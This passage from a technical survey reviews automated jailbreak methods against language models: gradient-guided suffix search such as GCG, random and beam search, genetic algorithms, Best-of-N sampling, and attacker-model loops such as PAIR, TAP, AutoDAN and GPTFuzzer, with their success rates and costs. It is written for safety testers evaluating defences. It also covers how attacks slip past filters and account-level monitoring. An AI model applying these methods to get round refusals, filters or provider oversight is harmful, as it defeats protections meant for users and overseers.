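Almost all of the computation goes into checking candidates. *Claudini* (2026), a comparison of 33 search methods, uses the common rule of thumb that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. The gradient requires one of each, so it takes about as much computation per step as three evaluations. The batch requires 512 evaluations, so the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the total.

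Zhao and colleagues measured 9.2 seconds per step for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. At that speed, 500 steps take about 77 minutes, and a test that needs a separate suffix for each of 100 requests takes more than five days. On Vicuna, a step took 4.8 seconds, so 500 steps take 40 minutes.

In each of these evaluations, the model processes the request, the suffix and the target opening together, and a single pass gives the probability of that opening. The model doesn't generate a reply, so these evaluations are not target calls. The tester still has to generate replies from the finished suffix and have a judge assess them.

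### The original comparison

Zou and colleagues first tested GCG on an unusually strict task, in which the model had to output a particular harmful string word for word. They used 100 such strings and gave each method 20 tokens and 500 steps. On Vicuna, GCG produced an exact match for 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. GBDA and another method, PEZ, produced none. On Llama 2, the success rates were 57% for GCG, 3% for AutoPrompt, and zero for the other two.

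AutoPrompt and GCG had the same batch size and shortlist size, so the large gap between them seems to come from GCG spreading its candidates over all positions. The gap was much smaller on an easier task, in which any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request counted as a success. On that task, AutoPrompt reached 95% and GCG 99% on Vicuna, and AutoPrompt reached 45% and GCG 56% on Llama 2.

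These results confirmed Carlini and colleagues' conjecture that the earlier attacks had failed because they were weak. They are now mainly of historical interest, because they don't show how well GCG works against current models, which have had three more years of safety training and often have filters around them.

### What later versions change

Most later methods keep GCG's loop and change one part of it. MAC adds momentum by blending each new gradient with those from earlier steps, so the peculiarities of any one suffix affect the shortlist less.

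I-GCG changes the gradient inside the model. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that passes from layer to layer. On the way back, part of the gradient goes through the layers and part goes straight along the running total. One version of I-GCG scales down the first part, on the theory that the second is a better guide to which tokens will help. (A separate method that replaces several tokens at once has the same name, so a tester should check which one a paper means.)

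TAO changes how the search ranks candidates. The usual estimate grows with distance, which is why "lamp" ranked ahead of "sky" in the toy example. With many dimensions, a distant token can score well even though it lies mostly in some other direction. TAO first looks for tokens that best match the direction in which the loss falls, then considers how far away they are.

AttnGCG adds an attention term to the loss. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it writes a new one. The term rewards suffixes that receive more attention while the model writes its reply, on the assumption that these suffixes have more control over the reply.

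*Claudini* gave every method the same amount of computation to make five open models produce random ten-token sequences, and all four variants did somewhat better than GCG. The average loss was 4.4 for GCG, 3.9 for MAC, 3.8 for AttnGCG, 3.4 for I-GCG and 3.3 for TAO. Automated tuning of GCG's settings, such as the batch size, also brought its loss down to 3.3, so a new variant that beats standard GCG may owe some of its lead to better settings. It probably doesn't owe all of it, because I-GCG reached 2.5 after the same tuning. The random sequences isolate the search from the rest of an attack, and *Claudini* left out the parts of TAO that work specifically against refusals.

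GCG is also inefficient because it chooses which positions to change uniformly at random. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, followed a run for 1,000 steps and found that the winning candidate usually replaced a token whose own gradient value was positive. Their method, MAGIC, changes only these tokens. If there are j of them, it replaces about √j at once, for example three out of nine. The success rate on Llama 2 rose from 54% to 74%, and the search ran up to 1.5 times as fast. On the random sequences in *Claudini*, however, MAGIC's average loss of 5.2 was worse than GCG's.

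### Making each step cheaper

The 512 evaluations take nearly all the time, so the obvious way to save time is to run fewer of them on the large model. Probe Sampling, a method from Zhao and colleagues, first scores all the candidates with a small "draft" model. In their main experiments this was GPT-2, which is far smaller than Llama 2.

The draft model's opinion is useful only if it resembles the target model's, and how closely the two agree changes from step to step. The search therefore also runs the target model on a small random sample of the candidates and compares how the two models rank them. It converts the rank correlation into an agreement score α between 0 and 1, and then keeps

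(1 − α) × 512 / R

of the candidates that the draft model scored best, where R is a number the tester sets in advance. With α = 0.75 and R = 8, for example, it keeps 16. The target model evaluates those 16, and the search picks the best candidate from among them and the random sample.

On Llama 2, this cut the time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds. The success rate also rose, from 69% to 81%, which is surprising for a method that discards information. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the added randomness keeps the search from being too greedy. But they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so both rates are probably too high.

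A poor draft model makes the search worse. The formula gives an α of 0.5 for two unrelated rankings, and with R = 8 the search would still discard all but 32 candidates, in effect at random. When Zhao and colleagues used Flan-T5 as the draft model, the success rate fell to 57%, below that of plain GCG.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the backward pass. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes long lists of intermediate numbers. The method uses a simple linear formula to predict the gradient from one of these lists. The formula is fitted to examples collected during ordinary GCG runs. The rest of GCG stays the same, including the exact evaluation of candidates.

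Predicted gradients worked about as well as real ones. On requests from HarmBench, the success rates were 51% and 49% for the small open model Qwen2.5-3B, 19% and 17% for Llama 2, and 4% and 5% for the newer Qwen3-4B. These differences are well within the margin of error. GCG seems to need only a rough indication of which tokens to try, as long as it checks them afterwards. Random suffixes with no search succeeded on 6% of the requests for Qwen2.5 and 8% for Llama 2. This rules out the idea that any junk text would work equally well, but it doesn't show how much the gradient contributes, because the random suffixes used neither the gradient nor the exact evaluation. A fairer test would choose candidates at random and then evaluate them in the usual way.

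Ciosek and colleagues report that their version processes prompts 1.5 to 3 times as fast. A tester who uses the original settings should not expect the same benefit, since the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the computation with those settings. Ciosek and colleagues' ordinary GCG runs took less than half a minute per suffix, while Zhao and colleagues measured 40 to 77 minutes, so Ciosek's team must have evaluated far fewer candidates. Their low success rates on Qwen3 therefore come from a very short search and are weak evidence that the model is robust. The predictor must also learn from examples for each new model and may need retraining when the model changes.

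### Replacing tokens with soft mixtures

For most of the search, continuous relaxation lets each position hold a mixture of tokens, such as 70% "sky" and 30% "lamp", instead of swapping one token for another. The model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. Because the weights can change by tiny amounts, the tester can use gradient descent, the standard method of following a slope downhill in small steps. Each step needs only one forward and one backward pass, and about 170 steps take as much computation as one GCG step.

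Lowering the loss this way is easy, and Zou and colleagues describe attacks on freely adjustable embeddings as relatively trivial. Carlini and colleagues had similar success with images, whose pixels can vary almost continuously. By altering an image, they made every image-reading model they tested produce the chosen toxic text. But a chatbot's users can only send text, so the search must turn each mixture into a real token, which can undo much of the reduction in loss.

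In the toy model, the best value of e for the second word is about 2.1, where the loss is 0.7 and the probability of "blue" is 50%. No word has this embedding, but a mixture of 67% "sky" and 33% "lamp" does. Choosing the word with the larger share gives "sky", with a loss of 1.6 and a probability of 20%. A mixture of 52% "run" and 48% "lamp" has practically the same embedding and soft loss, but choosing the word with the larger share gives "run", the word the search started with, and the probability of "blue" falls back to 2%. The soft loss therefore can't be used to predict which mixture will give the better word.

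The methods in this branch differ mainly in how they try to limit this damage:

- **GBDA** learns a set of probabilities for each position. During the search, it draws random samples from them that are close to single tokens, so the model mostly sees something like real text.
- **PEZ** keeps a soft embedding in the background. At each step, it finds the nearest real token, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to adjust the soft version.
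- **PGD**, short for projected gradient descent, adjusts the weights directly. After each step, they may no longer be valid proportions, so it moves them to the nearest set that is non-negative and adds up to 1.
- **ADC** starts with broad mixtures and gradually forces them onto fewer tokens.

PGD's correction also sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps by leaving fewer tokens in each mixture (*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, 2024). The method also measures how evenly the weight is spread and, when the spread is too even, pushes the mixture towards a single token. A later variant, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models Using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025), multiplies the weights by positive factors and rescales them to add up to 1, so they never become invalid.

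GBDA and PEZ both failed on the exact strings in the 2023 comparison. Zhao and colleagues think that very large models magnify the difference between a mixture and a real token. That can't be the whole explanation, because newer relaxations do much better. *Claudini* gave each method equal computation, and PGD and ADC had average losses of 4.4 and 4.5, almost the same as GCG's, while GBDA and PEZ had losses of about 11. ADC's loss also varied widely between models. It was 0.3 on Google's small Gemma 2 model, compared with 1.8 for GCG, but 8.6 on a Qwen model, compared with 7.6 for GCG. Trying only one of these methods therefore gives a tester little idea of what the others would find.

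### Limits of gradient-guided search

All of these methods need the model's weights, so an outsider testing a closed service must find strings on an open surrogate model and hope they transfer. If the target includes a safety filter, the search needs a loss that covers both the model and the filter, which requires access to the filter as well.

The output is often as unreadable as AutoPrompt's "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", or worse. This makes successful attacks harder to learn from, and a filter that flags improbable text can block them. Some structure occasionally appears. Zou and colleagues found one suffix with a fragment that amounted to an instruction to begin with "Sure", the opening that the loss rewarded. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* addresses the unreadability by taking its candidates from a language model trained to repair damaged text, so most of the words it considers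 fit the context.

Strange strings also may not convert back to the same tokens. The search works with token numbers, but a user sends text, which the service splits into tokens again. If the new tokens differ from the ones the search chose, the model receives a different suffix from the one that succeeded. Testers should therefore convert each finished suffix to text and back before counting it as a success.

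Finally, the search can get stuck in a local optimum, a suffix that no single replacement improves although much better suffixes exist. For instance, two tokens may help only as a pair, so that adding either one alone raises the loss. GCG tests random batches of replacements and can accept a worse suffix, which helps it avoid getting stuck, but often not enough. Simulated annealing, a standard remedy, accepts some worse candidates early on and fewer later. When Zhao and colleagues added it to GCG, the success rate on Llama 2 barely changed, from 69% to 68%.

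*Claudini* provides indirect evidence that this weakness matters. In its main experiment, AI agents wrote and tested new search algorithms, starting from the existing ones. The agents mostly recombined known components and tuned their settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to escape local optima, such as randomly changing part of the suffix when the loss had not fallen for a while.

A tester can guard against this by running the search from several starting suffixes and comparing the final losses. If they vary widely, some of the runs probably got stuck. The tester can also repeat a check that Carlini and colleagues used in 2023 by giving the search a few harmless targets already known to be reachable. If the search misses most of them, it is too weak to support any conclusion about a model on which it finds nothing.

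## Searching by random changes and repeated attempts

Almost all of GCG's computation goes into checking candidates, and the gradient only determines which ones it checks. Gradient-free methods also check candidates but find them in other ways. Random search picks changes at random, beam search takes tokens from the model's own predictions, and genetic algorithms recombine earlier candidates. Best-of-N sampling sends altered copies of a request until one works, without using failed attempts to guide later ones.

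### Random search with output scores

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses random search to find a 25-token suffix. Each iteration replaces a few neighbouring tokens at a random position. The only feedback is the log probability that the reply will begin with a chosen token such as "Sure", and the search keeps a change if it raises that number. The search runs for at most 10,000 iterations and can restart up to ten times.

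In the toy search, the initial ending "stone run" gives "blue" a probability of 0.02. Random search might first try "stone lamp" (0.01) and reject it, then try "lamp run" (0.03) and keep it, although "stone sky" would have given 0.20. It takes the first improvement it finds, while GCG compares a whole batch before choosing a change. But each iteration of random search needs one evaluation instead of 512, so it can take many poor steps for each step GCG takes.

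Random search depends heavily on its starting point. On Llama 2 7B, placing each of 50 requests inside a hand-written prompt succeeded on none of them, and adding random search to that prompt succeeded on half. When Andriushchenko and colleagues started the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request, it succeeded on all 50, according to a GPT-4 judge.

Some services report the probabilities of only the 20 most likely first tokens. This was usually enough, because a prompt could bring the chosen token into the top 20. Noise was a bigger problem. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent the same query to GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 times, the log probabilities varied even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of tokens. A reading can by chance make a suffix look better than it is, and the search will then reject real improvements that fall short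 of that reading. This kind of search is impossible if a service returns no probabilities, as was the case with Anthropic's Claude models.

### Beam search

Beam search builds the suffix from left to right. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) presents BEAST, which keeps k partial suffixes, known as the beam. At each step, it draws k next tokens for each partial suffix from the model's own predictions, which gives k² candidates. It keeps the k candidates that make the target opening most likely. It stops at a fixed length, 40 tokens in the main experiments, and returns the best suffix found at any step.

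With k = 2, the toy search might hold "stone" and "lamp". It extends them to "stone sky" (0.20), "stone lamp" (0.01), "lamp run" (0.03) and, say, "lamp red" (0.02), then keeps "stone sky" and "lamp run". It never goes back to change the first word, so it can recover from a bad early choice only if a better alternative is still in the beam.

BEAST is fast because it needs no gradients and relatively few evaluations. With k = 15, it scores 225 candidates at each of the 39 steps after the first, for a total of 8,775, compared with 256,000 in a standard GCG run. On Vicuna 7B it reached an 89% success rate in one minute on a single GPU. On Llama 2 7B it reached only 9% in one minute and 12% in two. Sadasivan and colleagues used a lenient rule, counting an attack as successful if any of five replies lacked a refusal phrase, but human raters who checked 50 of the Vicuna attacks judged 96% of them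 successful. Three of the seven models they tested complied with at least 93% of the requests without any attack, so the near-perfect scores on those models are not evidence of how well the method works.

BEAST picks tokens from the model's own predictions, so its suffixes are more readable than GCG's. A filter that blocked any prompt less probable than the least probable ordinary request reduced BEAST's one-minute success rate on Vicuna from 89% to 70%. A larger k makes the attack stronger but the text less natural. BEAST needs the model's next-token probabilities, so in practice it suits open models or services that reveal them.

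### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm maintains a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, used one to look for a single suffix that would work on many requests. They saw only the text of the replies, not probabilities, so they scored each reply by its similarity in meaning to the affirmative reply they wanted. To measure this, they used a separate model to convert both replies into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared the lists.

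The population consisted of 10 to 30 random token strings. To choose each parent for the next generation, the algorithm picked two strings at random and kept the better one. It cut two parents at the same point and swapped their tails, so that "stone sky" and "lamp run" would produce "stone run" and "lamp sky". It then replaced some tokens at random and kept the top fifth of the old population unchanged. Each run lasted 100 generations, so scoring every string on 50 requests per generation took 50,000 to 150,000 queries per run.

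Lapid and colleagues reported average success rates of at least 94% on both Vicuna and Llama 2, but their criterion for success was weak. They had instructed the models to begin with "Sure, here is a" if they knew the answer and with "No, I don't" otherwise, and they counted a reply as a success if it opened with the first phrase and contained no refusal phrase. The suffixes clearly changed which opening the models chose, but a reply can open affirmatively without giving a harmful answer.

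Researchers still use the approach. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) compares a starting population of random tokens with one of coherent sentences that a language model wrote from sampled words.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N makes small random changes to the characters of a request, sends the altered prompt, and has a judge read the reply. It repeats this until the judge finds a reply harmful or it has made N attempts. It doesn't use one attempt to improve the next, so a tester can run all of them at once.

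Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. It succeeded on 78% of the requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 0.6% and 0% for a single attempt with the unaltered request. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. These models are two years old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

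Hughes and colleagues read every flagged reply by hand, which was sensible because a judge's false positives accumulate over many attempts. But the search stopped on a request as soon as the judge flagged a reply, even if they later decided the flag was wrong, so some of their success rates may be a little too low.

Part of the success comes from the model's randomness, since a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. To measure this, Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered request 500 times. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, altered prompts succeeded on 68% of requests, about 3.5 times as many as unaltered ones. On GPT-4o, they succeeded on 56%, or 22 times as many. The alterations therefore matter, but no particular one seems special, since Hughes and colleagues found no pattern that distinguished successful prompts from failed ones.

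### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the same formula as for a judge's false alarms, except that p is now the chance that an attempt really succeeds. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 99.3%. For small p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts, or 300 when p is 1% and 3,000 when p is 0.1%.

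The same rule limits what a failed attack can prove. If p = 3% for a request, a hundred attempts will all fail about one time in twenty. A hundred failures are therefore reasonable evidence that p is below 3%, but p could still be 0.3%, and someone who made 1,000 attempts would then have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A real test averages over many requests, and some are much easier than others. The two cases below each have 100 requests with an average p of 1%. In the first, every request has p = 1%. In the second, ten requests have p = 9%, thirty have 0.3% and sixty have 0.02%.

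| Attempts per request | Success rate, all requests alike | Success rate, requests differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 49% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 92% |

A tester who makes only one attempt per request cannot tell the two cases apart. After a hundred attempts in the second case, the attack has succeeded on all the easy requests, and only the hard ones remain for further attempts. A tester who puts the average p into the formula will therefore overestimate how fast the success rate rises.

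Hughes and colleagues found that requests do differ in this way. They ranked requests by the number of attempts needed, and the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, so the same requests tended to be hard across models.

### Spread among altered prompts

Altered versions of the same request also differ in how often they succeed. When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt another 100 times, they got a harmful reply 46% of the time from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Few of these prompts worked reliably, but they succeeded far more often than a typical altered prompt.

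Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, describes both kinds of spread with a model borrowed from the physics of glass, in which a particle sits in a trap until a random jolt carries it over a barrier. Here, the trap is refusal and each response is one jolt. A request has a fixed barrier α, and each altered prompt adds a random barrier η. At temperature T, the chance that a response is harmful is

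p = e^(−α − η/T)

or 1 if this exceeds 1. With α = 2 and T = 1, an altered prompt with η = 0.5 succeeds 8% of the time, and one with η = 4 only 0.25% of the time. Five numbers describe a whole test: the average baseline barrier across requests, the average susceptibility to alterations, the spread of each, and the correlation between them.

If the tester sends N altered prompts and collects M responses to each, the success rate is the average over requests of

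1 − [average of (1 − p)^M over altered prompts]^N

With one response per altered prompt, the inner average depends only on the mean p for that request, so the spread among its altered prompts has no effect. The slow rise of the curve then comes entirely from the spread among requests. The spread among altered prompts matters when the tester collects several responses to each.

Suppose one altered prompt in twenty has p = 20% and the rest never work, which again gives an average of 1%. Sampling one response from each of a hundred altered prompts produces at least one success 63% of the time. Sampling ten responses from each of ten prompts does so 37% of the time, and sampling a hundred responses from one prompt does so only 5% of the time, because that prompt will probably be one that never works. If every response takes the same resources, using a new altered prompt for each is always best.

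A response to a new prompt can take more compute than another response to the same prompt, because the model has to process a new prompt before it can reply but can reuse that work for further responses. If processing the prompt in this example takes as much compute as four responses, a hundred altered prompts with one response each take 500 units. For 495 units, the tester can get five responses to each of 55 altered prompts, which raises the chance of success from 63% to 85%. For the small open model Qwen2.5-3B, Biroli calculates that about four responses per altered prompt is best when processing a prompt takes as much compute as one response, and about nine when it takes four times as much. One response per altered prompt is still best for a tester whose provider charges the full price of the prompt for every response.

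The trap model also bears on whether a short test can predict a long one. Hughes and colleagues had found that their curves roughly followed a power law, with −log(success rate) proportional to N^(−b), where N is the number of attempts and b is fixed. They used the first 1,000 attempts on text to predict the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Biroli argues that no fixed exponent exists. On Qwen2.5-3B, the exponent for the share of unbroken requests rose from 0.1 at two altered prompts to more than 2 at several hundred. Doubling the number of attempts therefore breaks about 7% of the remaining requests at the start and 75% later. This fits the earlier study, where the forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

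Biroli fitted the trap model to at most 100 altered prompts per request and predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 prompts. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for a rival formula. The experiments used open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Most of them added noise to the model's embeddings, which an outsider can't do, but a check with altered characters gave a similar fit. When human reviewers read replies that the main judge had flagged, they found only 14% harmful. The predictions held up with stricter judges, so the evidence for the shape of the curves is stronger than the evidence for their height.

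### What the attempts vary

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (July 2026) showed that the success of repeated attempts depends heavily on what changes between them, although the formula can suggest that enough attempts will defeat any defence. They tested SAGE, a defence that wraps each request in an instruction to assess it for harm before answering. The target model gives its assessment and its answer in a single response.

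They compared the character-level noise from the original Best-of-N with a structural re-encoding, which puts the whole request into a different form. They tested both on Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 HarmBench requests and 100 attempts at each. Without a defence, the two did about equally well, with character noise succeeding on 89 requests and re-encoding on 95. Under the SAGE defence, making a hundred attempts raised the success rate by only 3 percentage points with character noise, but from 4.7% to 67.0% with re-encoding. If every request had shared the same 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, a hundred attempts would have broken 99% of them, so the chance evidently varied a lot between requests here as well.

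The re-encoded prompt was identical in all 100 attempts. Only the target model's random sampling varied, producing a new answer each time and, under SAGE, a new safety verdict. In a rerun with a corrected encoding, removing this randomness cut the number of requests on which the attack succeeded from 59 to 16 under SAGE, but only from 96 to 83 without a defence.

To separate the effect of the prompt's form from that of variation between attempts, Zhang and colleagues tested further combinations and added LlamaGuard-3, an input filter. The table shows how many of the 100 requests each combination succeeded on within 100 attempts.

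| What the attacker sends | No defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, repeated | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Request with varying character noise | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Request with varying wording | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Re-encoded request, repeated | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Re-encoded request with varying wording | 99 | 74 | 57 |

SAGE was weak against the re-encoding, and varying the wording as well made no clear difference. Against the filter, the wording mattered most. The filter always returns the same result for the same prompt, so repeating a blocked prompt is useless, but each new wording is another chance to get past it.

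More attempts help only if they vary something the defence is sensitive to, which a count of distinct prompts does not show. Varied wording and character noise produced the same number of distinct prompts, but one classifier let varied wording through on 33 more requests than character noise, while another let it through on 26 fewer. Changing the form of the input can also help more than extra Best-of-N attempts at the same computing budget, as *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found with long harmless passages.

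A tester should also check that the attempts differ. Zhang and colleagues found that in an early version of their own experiment, a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed had made all hundred attempts identical. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each request. A low count may mean that the attempts were repeats, though it can also mean that a filter is returning the same standard refusal every time.

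The 67% figure overstates the practical danger. A judge found operationally useful detail for only 24 of the 100 requests, with a 95% interval of 13 to 28. SAGE also held up better on other models, where the re-encoding succeeded on 15 to 22 requests.

### Simple methods and visible queries

These methods are appealing because a tester can start with very little. Best-of-N needs only a way to alter text, access to the service and a judge, so it works on closed systems whose internals the tester can't see. It is a good first test because it is easy to set up, and if a defence fails it, the tester doesn't need a more sophisticated attack to show that the defence can be broken.

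The drawback of these methods is the number of queries they need. The figures below are the largest query counts in the experiments above, excluding the responses used for final scoring.

| Method | Feedback it needs | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | Probability of one chosen token | 100,000 per request |
| Beam search (k = 15) | Next-token probabilities | about 9,000 per request |
| Genetic algorithm | Text of the reply | 150,000 for one shared suffix |
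| Best-of-N | Text of the reply and a judge's verdict | 10,000 per request |

A commercial provider can log every one of these queries, whereas nobody else sees them when testers run their own copy of a model. Thousands of near-copies of the same request, nearly all of them refused, are an obvious pattern, and a provider that spots it can suspend the account. The success rates above apply only to attacks that nobody interrupts.

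A limit on attempts can protect a system even if every request would eventually succeed with unlimited attempts. If the chance of success per attempt, p, is 0.1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, but only a 10% chance if the provider suspends the account after 100. An attacker with ten accounts has a 63% chance again, unless the provider can link them. A tester should therefore report the success rate at several values of N, the number of attempts, including the number the service's monitoring would realistically allow.

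## Using a language model to write the attacks

Best-of-N can need thousands of attempts because it doesn't use refusals to guide later attempts. An attacker model can read a refusal and rewrite the whole prompt in response, so methods that use an attacker model typically allow only dozens or hundreds of calls to the target per request.

### PAIR: revising after each response

The simplest of these methods is Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced. The tester gives the attacker model a system prompt that states the goal and includes a few examples. Each round then has four steps:

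1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt, along with a short assessment of how it improves on the last one.
2. The target model replies.
3. A judge decides whether the reply is a success.
4. If it is not, the prompt, reply and verdict go into the attacker's conversation, and the attacker tries again.

Suppose a tester wants a limerick about cheese, but the target model refuses to write about cheese. If it replies "I can't discuss dairy products", the attacker can infer that the subject caused the refusal and refer to it indirectly in the next prompt. A search that uses only a score wouldn't have this information.

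PAIR's memory is the attacker's chat history, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. The search stops at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds. Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate attacker conversations of up to three rounds, so each request took at most 90 target calls. They kept the conversations short because most successes came in the first or second round. With more than 50 rounds, results got worse because the attacker started repeating itself. Much of PAIR's strength seems to come from running many separate conversations.

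PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against the open model Vicuna, using an average of ten calls per success. It reached 48% on GPT-4, but only 4% on Llama 2 and 0% on Claude 2. The conversations used three versions of the attacker's system prompt, which suggested role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority. Role-play alone produced 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna.

### TAP: branching and pruning

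*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which extends PAIR by following several lines of revision at once. In each round, the attacker writes four revisions of every prompt it holds. An evaluator model discards any revision that changes the request, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10, and the search keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round. Each branch keeps its own history of prompts, replies and scores. The search stops at the first score of 10 or after ten rounds.

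These settings allow up to 4 + 16 + (8 × 40) = 340 target calls, but most searches end much sooner. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP averaged 22.5 calls and succeeded on 84% of requests, while PAIR averaged 47.1 calls and succeeded on 44%.

Mehrotra and colleagues removed each addition in turn. Without branching, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell to 48%, even though they repeated that version up to 40 times per request. Without the topic check, the success rate fell to 72% and the average number of calls rose to 55.4. The calls increased because an attacker that keeps failing to get a limerick about cheese may drift into asking for one about milk, which makes the reply useless. The lower success rate is more surprising, since the check only removes prompts, but Mehrotra and colleagues point out that only ten prompts survive each round, so off-topic prompts can crowd out all the others.

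*AutoRed* (2025) also screens prompts before they reach the model under test. A small trained verifier scores each prompt, and the attacker rewrites those with low scores.

### Evolving human-written prompts

PAIR and TAP start from the bare request, while two other methods start from jailbreaks people wrote and use a language model to vary them.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) takes its name from "Do Anything Now", a well-known series of role-play prompts. A language model first rewrites one of these prompts many times to create a population for a genetic algorithm. In each generation, the algorithm keeps the best prompts unchanged, swaps sentences between others, and has the language model reword some of the results. It also scores each word by averaging the scores of the prompts that contain it and blending that average with the word's score from the previous round. It then uses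 the best words to replace near-synonyms in other prompts. The algorithm carries the population and the word scores from one round to the next. It stops when the target model's reply contains no refusal phrase or when it reaches its iteration limit.

Like GCG, AutoDAN scores a prompt by the probability that the target model begins its reply affirmatively. It therefore needs the target's token probabilities, which the other methods in this family do not.

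On Llama 2 without a system prompt, a basic version of AutoDAN that started from a generic instruction succeeded on 28% of requests, as judged by a language model. Starting from the human-written prompt raised this to 42%, using a language model for the rewording raised it to 58%, and adding the word-level search raised it to 66%. GCG reached 43% in the same test. The human starting point and the model's rewording contributed more than the refinements to the genetic algorithm. AutoDAN did poorly when Llama 2 had a protective system prompt.

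*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) borrows from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it altered inputs until something breaks. The program starts with 77 human-written templates, each with a gap for the question. In each round, it picks a template and has ChatGPT write a new one in a similar style, combine it with another template, add text to it, shorten it or rephrase it. The program then inserts the question and sends the result to the target. If a trained classifier marks the reply as a success, the program adds the new template to the pool it picks from. The search for a single question stops at the first success or after 500 target calls.

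Choosing which template to change involves a trade-off between proven templates and neglected ones. A standard rule gives each template the score

score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where r̄ is the template's average reward, n is the number of times the program has picked it, N is the total number of rounds, and c sets the weight of the second term. After 100 rounds with c = 0.5, a template with an average reward of 0.5 and 49 picks scores 0.71. One with a reward of 0.3 and only 4 picks scores 0.98, so the program tries it next.

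GPTFuzzer applies this rule to a family tree of templates, with two changes that keep it from favouring a single lineage. It sometimes picks an older template partway down the tree, and it reduces the reward for long lines of descent. On Llama 2, the best template it found worked on 60% of questions, compared with 55% under the plain rule, 37% with random selection, and 20% for the best human-written template.

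None of the 77 original templates worked on Llama 2 for 46 of the 100 questions. Starting from the five best templates, GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 46, with an average of 22 calls. Starting only from templates that had never worked on any question, it still succeeded on 21. A defence that blocks known jailbreaks may therefore fail against variations of them.

The classifier's mistakes could have inflated these results, since it wrongly counted 2.7% of failed replies as successes in a check on ChatGPT's answers. At that rate, 500 attempts would almost certainly produce a false success on every question. But 25 questions had no recorded success in the second run, so the classifier must have made far fewer mistakes on most of Llama 2's replies.

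Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the new templates often resemble the old ones, so the method is unlikely to discover a new kind of attack. The method also leaves the question unchanged, so a keyword filter could still catch it.

### Storing strategies

PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN start afresh with each request. AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps a library of strategies to use on later requests. Despite its name, it is closer to PAIR than to AutoDAN, because an attacker model writes each prompt, the target replies and a scorer model rates the reply.

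When one attempt scores higher than another, an additional model compares the two prompts and describes what changed. For example, if a plain request for the cheese limerick scores 2 and a version presented as a museum label scores 6, the program adds an entry for "museum framing" to the library, with a gain of 4. It files the entry under the reply to the weaker prompt.

If a later request meets a similar refusal, the program finds the library entries whose replies are closest in meaning to that refusal and gives the attacker the strategies with the largest gains. If it finds only strategies that worked poorly, it prompts the attacker to avoid them and devise a new one. The program stops working on a request when the score passes a set threshold or the attempts run out, but it keeps the library for later requests.

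Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 88.5% on a version of GPT-4 Turbo, or 93.4% after they added seven human-designed strategies to the library. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that building the library takes 60,000 model calls, after which each request on GPT-4o takes only six. The initial stage therefore adds 600 calls per request in a test with 100 requests, but only six in a test with 10,000.

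### Rewarding variety

A search that stops at its first success reveals one weakness per request, and it may be the same weakness every time. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) searches for varied prompts as well as successful ones. It stores them in a grid, which might have a row for each type of harm and a column for each style of attack, and keeps the best prompt found so far in each cell.

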